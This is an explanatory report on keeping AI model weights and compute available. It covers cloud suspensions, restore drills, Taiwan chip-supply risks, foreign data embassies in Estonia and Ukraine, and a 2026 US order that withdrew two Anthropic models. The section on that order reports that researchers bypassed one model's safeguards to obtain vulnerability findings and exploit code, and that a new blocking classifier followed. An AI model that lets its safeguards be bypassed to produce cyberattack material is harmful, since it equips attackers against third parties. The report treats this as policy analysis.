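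Google restored the account seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent request. The disks took about another hour and a half to recover, the network took longer, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it later that month. An AI developer with weights at two providers should check for the same kind of link, such as a single login system or a list of file locations kept at only one of them.

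### Restore drills

In a restore drill, staff rehearse recovering data from a backup as if the original were lost. GitLab, which stores software projects, learned that it needed such drills in January 2017, when an engineer accidentally deleted its main database. Its regular backups had been failing for some time because of mismatched software versions, and its email system had rejected the warnings. The company recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier for a test.

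A realistic drill for recovering weights would forbid staff from using the normal account, the normal key service, and the company's chat and email. They would fetch the offline copy and the paper key, load the model on machines that had never held it, ask it a fixed set of questions, and compare its answers with those recorded when the weights were saved. One cabinet of AI processors is enough for this. The comparison would catch a checkpoint that was already corrupt when it was saved.

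Recovery drills cover only the failures that someone has thought of. Amazon's engineers are as practised at recovery as any, but in October 2025 they faced a system state for which they had no procedure. Each drill also puts decrypted weights on machines that don't usually hold them and gives more people a reason to handle the decryption key. A developer therefore has to guard the test site as carefully as the main one during the drill and wipe it afterwards.

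## Chip and equipment suppliers shared by every site: Taiwan's earthquakes and the wait for replacements

Restored weights are useful only on machines that can run them. TSMC makes most of the processors in those machines, largely in Taiwan, from designs by Nvidia, Google and others. All of a developer's sites depend on TSMC for new and replacement hardware, however far apart they are. Earthquakes interrupted TSMC's production in April 2024 and January 2025, and production recovered within days both times.

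### Two earthquakes

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Taiwan's east coast on 3 April 2024. TSMC told Fortune (2024) that it had evacuated some sites and briefly halted production. The earthquake damaged a few tools but none of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Chen and Lin of the trade publication DIGITIMES report that more than 70% of the equipment was working again within 10 hours, and more than 80% in the newest fabs (chip factories). TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that all the fabs were back to normal within three days. After insurance, the earthquake cost TSMC about NT$3 billion (US$92 million).

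The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost more because its epicentre, in Chiayi county in the south-west, was closer to TSMC's southern fabs. TSMC evacuated its central and southern sites. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* reported an estimate of up to 20,000 damaged wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs make chips. TSMC (2025) confirmed that it had scrapped some wafers but gave no number. It put the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, a little over half a day's revenue, and left its forecast for the year unchanged. Production returned to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

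Distance helped TSMC too. Its original base at Hsinchu is about 200 km north of its southern fabs, the same distance as the German figure for backup data centres. Hsinchu felt much milder shaking in January 2025. The pattern was similar in March 2010, when TSMC lost about a day and a half of production, mostly in the south, after an earthquake of the same magnitude (TSMC, 2010). But one fab can replace another's lost output only if it makes the same kind of chip, and in January 2025 the production lines for AI processors were mostly in the south.

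Neither earthquake showed what would happen if production stopped for months. In September 1999 a much more destructive earthquake killed about 2,400 people in central Taiwan and interrupted power to Hsinchu's chip plants for days. TSMC warns in its 2024 annual report that a prolonged disruption could reduce its capacity and cause it to lose important customers. It also has less spare capacity to catch up than it used to. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, describes its lines for 3-nanometre chips, among the most advanced, as continuously full. A blockade or war would be worse than any of these earthquakes, because it could cut off the whole island at once.

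### How much still comes from Taiwan

An AI processor combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins them into one unit, and the leading method is TSMC's CoWoS. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces the supply chain of a typical Nvidia processor. TSMC makes the logic chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. After packaging, contractors such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the servers.

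Nearly all of the most advanced logic chips came from Taiwan when the April 2024 earthquake struck. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, puts the island's share at 92% (a 2021 figure) and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. TSMC's first Arizona fab came online later in 2024.

That fab has only slightly reduced the dependence on Taiwan. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that it makes about 30,000 wafers a month, while TSMC's plants in Taiwan make 250,000 to 300,000 advanced ones (New York Times interview, summarised in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, 2026). On those figures, about nine-tenths of TSMC's advanced wafers still come from Taiwan at the end of 2026. The Arizona chips also go back there for packaging, so finished AI processors depend on the island even more than wafers do.

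TSMC is adding packaging capacity in Chiayi, the county where the January 2025 earthquake was centred. One plant there is already in mass production, and the county government expects the enlarged site's infrastructure to be complete by 2031, according to Qin and Yang in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

### A lost site and a long wait

If deliveries from Taiwan stopped tomorrow, every training campus would keep running, but developers would take longer to recover from any other loss, such as a site knocked out by a fire or a drone strike.

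Suppose a developer with four equal sites loses one and waits either 3 or 24 months for replacement capacity. As before, each site has a 1% chance of being lost in a year.

| | 3-month wait | 24-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Computing lost, measured in months of all four sites' work | 0.75 | 6 |
| Delay to a 90-day training run that starts on the day of the loss | 22.5 days | 30 days |
| Chance of losing at least one more site during the wait | 0.75% | 5.9% |

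The longer wait hardly affects a single training run, which the other three sites can finish in 120 days. It has a much larger effect on the developer's plans for the next two years, and it makes the developer almost eight times as likely to lose a second site before the first is back.

The example assumes that the three surviving sites stay the same size, but chips wear out. If 3% a year failed beyond repair and were not replaced, the survivors would lose about 6% of their capacity in two years. The larger harm would be to growth. A developer that planned to double its computing capacity every year would expect to have the equivalent of sixteen of its present sites after two years, but without deliveries it would have three at most. The lost site would account for one of the thirteen missing sites, and the lack of deliveries for the other twelve. Its rivals would stop growing too, so a company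 that already had plenty of chips would keep its lead.

A war over Taiwan could also make the loss of a site more likely just as replacement chips became unavailable. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy and water networks for at least five years, in order to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites this as a threat to data centres, which need both power and cooling water. A developer with four American sites could therefore face sabotage at several of them during such a war. The 5.9% in the table excludes this correlated hazard because it is based on the assumption that losses are unrelated.

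### Other parts of the queue

A campus needs more than processors, and some of its electrical equipment takes longer to arrive. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* reports lead times from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy:

| Equipment | Lead time | When a developer would have to reorder it |
|---|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | The servers are destroyed |
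| Transformers | 2–3 years | The damage reaches the site's substation |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | The site generates its own power and loses its turbines |

The wait for a damaged site therefore depends on what survives. A fire confined to a server hall does not damage the transformers, while a bomb on the substation may leave every server intact but unusable for two years. Microsoft's campus near Atlanta took thirty months to build. If a similar campus lost its buildings and the turbines it depended on, the buildings could be ready again in thirty months, but turbines ordered that day would take about five years to arrive.

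These waits apply to a new customer placing a new order. A large developer usually has equipment on the way already and can send it to the damaged site, which could shorten the wait to months but would delay the opening of its next campus.

The queues show little sign of shortening. In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would last at least until the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, yet manufacturers are wary of building many new factories in case demand falls again. For a reliable supply, data centres that generate their own power need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they use, and ordering this redundant equipment lengthens the queue for other buyers.

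In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the IEA still listed slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on data-centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Even so, the agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from the 950 it had projected in April. With demand that high, suppliers have little reason to keep equipment in stock for emergencies.

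### The same part at every site

Shared suppliers can also cause the initial loss. If a developer fits every site with the same processor, firmware or cooling pump, any defect in that part is present at every site. The Hewlett Packard Enterprise disks had such a defect. In 2024 Intel confirmed that faulty firmware in two generations of its desktop processors had raised their voltage too high, which permanently damaged some of them. An update protected the rest but could not repair the damaged ones.

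A fault like that in an AI processor would be especially hard to recover from. A developer with four one-gigawatt sites has about $120 billion of computing hardware, going by Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion a gigawatt. Replacing all of it would take far longer than replacing one site's hardware, and other customers with the same chip would need replacements at the same time. The company that made the defective parts might also be the only one able to make the replacements.

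The controls for power distribution, cooling and fire suppression also come from a small set of vendors, whose own supply chains are hard to trace, according to the American Security Project. Someone who tampered with one vendor's product could reach data centres run by many companies. Nearby water utilities are also exposed to attack. In November 2023 hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. Water systems across the country, including the kinds that supply large groups of data centres, use similar controllers.

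A developer can reduce this risk by fitting one site with a different make of cooling controller, or by buying its processors in several batches and testing each. The draft SL5 standard for protecting weights from the most capable state attackers also calls for diverse suppliers. Running two different systems takes extra work, and the two can't share spare parts.

Using different suppliers can also make the weights easier to steal. If tampered equipment at any one site is enough to steal them, a spy needs to corrupt only the more careless of two suppliers. Having two suppliers still makes it harder for a saboteur to stop every site, because both would have to fail.

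### Fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona campus is the largest attempt to move advanced production out of Taiwan. The company has committed $265 billion to its American operations, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 planned fabs and packaging plants. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026.

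New fabs open slowly. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab at the end of 2026 and into the third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). SETN reports that the second should begin production by the third quarter of 2027, with technology about two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. Taiwanese rules require overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind. According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity once all the fabs then announced are finished, so most of it would still be in Taiwan.

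Packaging is the more urgent gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Arizona makes about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers, so if TSMC gave AI processors priority over phone chips there, the fab could make a useful share of the logic chips these four companies need. However, AI's share of advanced logic production has probably grown since 2025, and some newer designs need technology that Arizona does not have yet. AI chips made in Arizona would also still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or yield in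 the meantime.

That paper is about enforcing international agreements on AI, which is easier when chip production is concentrated. With so few plants, inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the plant to the data centre, and governments could halt production in an emergency. Building more plants in more countries would make chip supply more resilient but such agreements harder to enforce.

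### A second chip design

A developer that uses chips from two designers is protected if one design turns out to be faulty. Anthropic, for example, uses processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a firmware bug in one family would leave the others running. Some training methods can also mix chip generations in one run. Supporting several families takes a lot of engineering, because code tuned for one runs slowly or not at all on another.

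Using a second chip design gives little protection against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon processors as drawing on the same supply of TSMC wafers and CoWoS packaging. Samsung can make logic chips in South Korea, but moving a design from one manufacturer to another takes so long that a developer would have to arrange it before the crisis.

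A shortage may also affect some chip designers more than others. Nvidia is said to be taking more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2026, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. If capacity shrank, designers with smaller shares could wait longer, so a developer that had spread its orders might get some chips from each designer or very few from any.

### Stored spares and idle sites

The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant data centre as one with a duplicate of everything, including the AI hardware. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, duplicating four one-gigawatt sites would cost $176 billion. A single spare site of the same size would cost $44 billion and cover the loss of any one of the four.

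Storing only the computing hardware, to install in a repaired building, is cheaper but still hard to justify. Thirty billion dollars of processors that go out of date over five years lose $6 billion of value a year. If one site's computing is worth $12 billion a year, spares that save the developer a 24-month wait are worth $24 billion when it needs them. With four sites and a 1% annual risk at each, the chance of needing them is about 4% a year, so the expected benefit is just under $1 billion a year. That chance would have to be 25% a year for the spares to break even. If the normal wait were only three months, they would never break even.

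The result is different for equipment that is slow to replace but lasts for decades. A spare power transformer costs millions of dollars rather than billions and will be almost as useful in ten years as it is today. If all four campuses use the same design, one spare can cover any of them, but a defect in that design could affect all four. Interchangeable spares are probably worth that risk for transformers, which usually fail one at a time and take years to replace. Buying different designs makes more sense for software-driven controllers, since one shared flaw can stop them all on the same day.

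Keeping enough spare processors to cover ordinary breakdowns, perhaps a few per cent of the fleet, also makes sense, and the developer would use most of them anyway. Storing spare transformers and processors does not make the weights harder to keep secret, because unused equipment holds no weights.

### Capacity at a competitor

Renting from another company would avoid the cost of idle hardware, but there is little to rent. The American Security Project found that demand for AI computing outpaces supply and that only about 1% of data-centre capacity is available. In May 2026, an estimated 60% of the new capacity planned for 2027 was also stalled, mostly for lack of power.

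A developer could sign a contract in advance for the right to use a competitor's machines after a disaster. If the competitor has to keep them idle, the developer will pay nearly as much as it would for its own spare site. If the competitor can use them in the meantime, the price should be lower, but the competitor will have to stop its own work when the developer needs them. It might accept that after a fire at the developer's site. During a stoppage in Taiwan, however, the competitor could not buy more chips at any price, so it would have strong reasons to delay handing over the machines or to pay the penalty instead.

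The arrangement also puts usable weights on machines that a rival's employees maintain. Some developers already accept this risk, as Anthropic does by renting from Google. An emergency contract adds another group of people who could steal unreleased weights, and the developer would have to check the competitor's security beforehand because there would be no time after the disaster.

A developer can most easily free up capacity by cutting back its own less urgent work. Suppose two of its four sites serve customers and the other two run training and experiments. If it loses any one site, it can still serve all its customers from two of the remaining sites and use the third for research. Research then runs at half its previous speed until the replacement arrives. A three-month wait sets research back by six weeks, and a 24-month wait sets it back by a year.

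## Government data stored abroad: Estonia and Ukraine

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people on Russia's border, also plans for losing control of its territory, which most backup plans don't cover. Since 2018 it has kept copies of its most important databases in Luxembourg, about 1,600 km away, under a treaty that protects them from Luxembourg's police and courts. Ukraine moved its government data abroad in a hurry in 2022, with the help of American cloud companies.

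### What Estonia keeps in Luxembourg

The site, which Estonians call a data embassy, is a room that Estonia leases from Luxembourg's government in a data centre in Betzdorf. e-Estonia (2020), the state's information service on digital government, lists ten databases chosen for it, covering court files, the treasury, land ownership, land boundaries, businesses, taxpayers, the population, identity documents, pensions and the State Gazette. The State Gazette holds the country's laws, which have no paper version, according to DW.

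Estonian officials already carried backups to the country's embassies every three months. In 2018, state auditors found that these covered only five of the ten critical databases and that nobody had tested whether they worked, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. The databases' owners told the auditors that a quick recovery was probably impossible because it also required working application software and support staff.

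Estonia sends the copies to Luxembourg over a network rather than physically carrying them there. How often it updates them depends on the database, ranging from real-time copying to periodic backups, according to e-Estonia.

### The 2017 agreement

Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve it in Luxembourg's parliament, includes the full text. Luxembourg officials, including police, soldiers and judges, may not enter the room without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval only in a fire or similar emergency. Nobody may search the room, requisition it or seize its contents to settle a debt. The data counts as Estonian state archives, and Estonia may encrypt its communications. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own.

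The data embassy is not legally an embassy. Luxembourg's government explained in the bill that the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects diplomatic missions, does not apply to it. Laura Kask, a legal adviser on the project, said in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the convention covered a server room. Luxembourg's law still applies at the site wherever international and EU law leave gaps, so Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, overstated Estonia's authority when he told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

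Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must guard the archives like its own until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This clause would matter most if Estonia were occupied and a government installed by the occupier asked for the data, because Luxembourg would have to decide who represented Estonia.

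Estonia has reason to worry about such decisions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept gold at the Bank of England before the Second World War. Britain froze it after the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, then sold it in 1967 to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. Britain gave back the same amount of gold only after the three states regained independence, but a government that deleted a database could not replace it.

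### What the arrangement cannot do

Under the agreement, three arbitrators settle disputes, and their decision is final. But they have no means of forcing a government to comply, so a future Luxembourg government could keep or destroy the disks and accept the diplomatic consequences. The agreement also doesn't stop a hacker who obtains an Estonian administrator's login.

The site was also built for backups, with live services left to a second phase. e-Estonia's *Data embassy* now says it can run the most critical services too. In 2023, however, officials working on the project said they still could not keep live databases continuously synchronized between the two countries.

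Even a live copy would help only people who could reach it. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *The state can maintain a number of critical services* (2026) notes that Estonia's international cables are duplicated, so traffic can switch if one breaks. The auditors were less satisfied with plans for damage to cables inside the country. Officials can now run the state's crisis website from a cloud abroad, but *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage* adds that Estonians still need a working connection to read it.

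### Ukraine's move in 2022

Before the invasion, Ukraine's government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, because the law barred it from using public clouds. According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russian troops crossed the border.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) warned in December that Ukraine's planned cloud law would take effect only six months after publication, and that another new law might forbid processing personal data abroad until then. Ukraine expressly permitted copies abroad only after the invasion, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. On 12 March 2022, the cabinet let public bodies put their systems in foreign clouds. Three days later, parliament approved backups of state registers on foreign clouds or on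 disks in Ukrainian embassies until six months after the end of martial law, but excluded Russia, countries under sanctions and their close allies.

The copying had started by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) reported that Liam Maxwell of Amazon met Ukraine's ambassador in London for lunch on the day of the invasion. Amazon then sent three Snowballs, rugged storage devices, from Dublin through Poland, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). They reached Ukraine within three days.

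Amazon reported in *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022, updated April 2023) that more than 10 petabytes had been moved to its cloud. The data came from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. If each Snowball held 80 terabytes, a common size at the time, the first three could have carried about 2% of the data in one trip. The rest must have gone over the network or on later trips.

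PrivatBank, which serves 40% of Ukrainians, moved 4 petabytes and 270 applications in less than 45 days. That is an average of just over 8 gigabits per second, fast enough to send a 14-terabyte checkpoint in under four hours. Microsoft moved systems for 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies, and provided $107 million of services for free.

What the Russians hit is harder to establish. Microsoft reported that an early cruise missile attack targeted a government data centre, but did not name the site or describe the damage. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) refers to ballistic missiles and several data centres, also without naming the sites. At least one attack therefore seems well supported, but the public accounts do not show which data would have been lost without the move. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell cloud services,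 credit the cloud with keeping the government working.

Hackers remained a threat after the move. In December 2024, a cyberattack took many of the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers offline for weeks. A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted the main databases and backups in Poland. Ukraine restored the registers, so at least one good copy must have survived.

### Distance and consent

Estonia is about 350 km across at its widest. It has room for two data centres 200 km apart, as Germany's BSI recommends, but one invasion could capture both. A copy meant to survive the loss of the country has to be kept in another country, where a different government controls the police, the courts and the power supply. Estonia therefore needs that government's consent to store the copy there.

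The host's alliances matter too. Ukraine's copies were probably safe because an attack on a NATO or EU country would have risked a much wider war. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2022 that "Russian missiles can’t destroy the cloud", Nextgov reported, but Iranian drones have since put cloud data centres in the Gulf out of action.

A copy abroad does not keep the original secret. An occupying army that captures a government server room can read whatever is on the disks unless someone has encrypted or wiped them. Exposing the data would be serious for a population register, and for unreleased model weights it could be worse than losing every copy.

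### Treaty or contract

Estonia began its project in 2015, signed the treaty in 2017 and opened the site in 2018. Ukraine could not wait that long, so it signed contracts with cloud companies that gave it storage within days and machines that could run services as well as hold backups. In February 2025 the government allowed agencies to leave data abroad after the war and introduced a standard contract for cloud services, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* (2025). By then more than 100 registers and other systems were in the cloud.

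Estonia's advantage is that the host government has promised not to send police into the building. A cloud contract binds only the company, which normally has to obey a local court order whatever it has promised its customer. Estonia also owns the equipment, so no cloud company can suspend its account, as Google did to Railway by mistake. Ukraine depended on companies and host governments that wanted to help it. With less foreign support, a country might have waited longer for the same companies to help, or their governments might not have let them.

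Some public bodies don't need a treaty to store data abroad. Lithuania's state health insurance fund also keeps a backup in Luxembourg, but it uses a commercial service from the Lithuanian company Telecentras, according to a September 2026 press release, ELTA's *Valstybinės ligonių kasos rezervinė duomenų kopija*. If the fund encrypts that backup and has another copy at home, a seizure in Luxembourg would mostly be an inconvenience. A treaty is more useful when the foreign copy might be the only one left.

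No treaty of this kind has yet faced a serious test. The Tony Blair Institute considers it uncertain whether such guarantees would be credible under pressure, and warns that a host could use measures short of seizure, such as regulatory delays during a trade dispute. It recommends that governments never hand over control of encryption keys, identity systems or access rights.

### Which AI assets could go abroad

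An AI developer can't sign a treaty, but its government could negotiate one for it and might want a say over the weights in return. Without a treaty, a developer's position abroad is closer to Ukraine's than to Estonia's. An American company would also still be subject to US government orders after moving its weights abroad.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published in August, asks which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions and under what conditions. It names several risks to the United States:

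- Spies or insiders could steal weights or sabotage a site.
- The host state could use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.
- If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, their hosts would gain leverage in diplomatic disputes.
- A site in an unstable region could be attacked, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its physical safety.

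This is a scoping paper for a nine-month project, so it does not rank countries or estimate how likely each risk is. Brookings discloses that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project. Google builds data centres in many countries and would benefit from a finding that foreign sites are acceptable under the right conditions. The paper starts from the premise that some foreign sites are acceptable, though it includes serious discussion of the dangers.

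The answer depends largely on what the site would hold:

| What the foreign site holds | What it helps the developer survive | What a hostile host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, with the key kept elsewhere | Loss of every copy at home | Delete or withhold the copy |
| A running model | The same, plus an outage of the home sites | Take usable weights, or order changes to the service |
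| A training cluster | The same, plus loss of some training capacity at home | Take weights and training code, or stop the work |

The encrypted copy is the easiest to justify. Two terabytes of weights cost about $46 a month to store at a common list price, and a host that seizes the disk can't read them. If the developer has other copies elsewhere, it loses little from a seizure, and the host gains hardly any leverage. But if the only key is at home, a disaster that destroys the home sites could make the foreign copy useless. The developer could instead split the key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it, and keep one at home and the other two in different foreign countries. No single government could then read the weights by seizing what was on its territory, and the developer could still recover them if it lost everything at home.

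A running model needs its weights in usable form. Some processors make theft harder by keeping data in memory encrypted during use. But researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access could defeat several such protections with equipment costing under $1,000, and a host government could easily get that access. Running models abroad does give nearby customers faster answers, and may keep their service available if cables or sites elsewhere fail. A developer could limit the damage from theft by running only released models abroad, perhaps smaller ones, and keeping unreleased weights at home.

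Placing a training cluster abroad creates the most dependence on the host country. Brookings points out that training is much less tied to a location than answering users' requests, so a developer can train wherever electricity is plentiful. But the host country can halt work on machines worth tens of billions of dollars by cutting off power or blocking replacement parts. If half of a developer's capacity were in one foreign country, losing access to it would double the time needed for a training run that used every site.

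A notice period like Estonia's 24 months would give the developer plenty of time to retrieve its files, but not enough to replace a campus like Microsoft's near Atlanta, which took 30 months to build.

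## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models, June 2026

A government can also withdraw a model from its users without touching any site. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, but for those weeks it could not legally serve them to most of its customers.

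### Withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released the two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Yun (2026) announced on the AWS blog that Amazon offered Fable from its regions in northern Virginia and Stockholm, so there was presumably a working copy of the weights on each side of the Atlantic.

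The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under these rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, a group that included some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

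Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to an AWS status message copied by the monitoring site IsDown. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. AWS's product page for Claude Fable 5 had listed 9 June 2027 as the model's earliest possible retirement date, so customers had reason to expect at least a year of service.

One of those customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

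The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable running in at least five Amazon regions, up from two before the order, but a second order would have stopped it in all five just as quickly.

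### The two sides' reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited powers over technology that foreign military intelligence services might use, but did not explain why these models needed controls. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

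*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. He also said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public.

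Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only what was in Amazon's report. Anthropic also describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so the government had grounds to worry about what the shared underlying model could do. The dispute was over whether Fable's safeguards stopped users from accessing that ability.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Lutnick said the controls were withdrawn because of a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

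Members of Congress had trouble learning more. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence the department had and whether it had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

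### Why a second region did not help

The order applied to Anthropic regardless of where its machines were. US export rules also apply to American technology abroad, so the copy in Stockholm was subject to them. Even a treaty like Estonia's with Luxembourg would not have helped, because it restricts the host country's police, not the owner's own government.

If a customer uses two regions that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both should be down together for about 32 seconds a year. Fable was unavailable for between 18 and 19 days, equal to roughly 50,000 years of such overlapping downtime. In the beta-factor model, an order to the owner falls entirely under the shared term because it affects every region at once.

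Losing permission to serve a model is easier to reverse than losing its weights. Anthropic could restore Fable within a day of getting permission because its weights, machines and staff were still in place. If it had lost every copy of the weights, it would have had to train the model again first. A government can also force a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models that it had built with users' pictures. A company that complies with such an order has to delete its backups as well.

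A customer can prepare for a withdrawal by regularly testing its software on a second model. In June, Opus 4.8 was the easiest substitute, because customers could use it through the same accounts. A model from another company would also have protected them if the order had covered everything Anthropic sells.

But two American companies are subject to the same government's orders. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch only in July. This was milder than a withdrawal because OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had, but a customer that wanted protection from American orders would need a model from another country or one it could run itself.

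### What governs a copy held abroad

Lutnick's order used four terms that cover more than shipping a disk overseas:

| Term | Meaning | Example with model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | Copying the weights from Virginia to Stockholm |
| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | Copying them from Stockholm to Frankfurt |
| In-country transfer | Changing the user or the use within one foreign country | Giving the Stockholm copy to a Swedish company |
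| Deemed export | Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States | Letting a Canadian engineer on a work visa open the file in California |

Leaving an existing copy where it is does not fall under any of the four. Published accounts of the order do not mention any demand that Anthropic delete its foreign copies or move them back to the US. Anthropic could have kept an idle copy in Stockholm but would have needed a licence to move it to Frankfurt.

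In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set a general rule for weights. It created a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most capable models. Developers would have needed a licence to export them, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could download.

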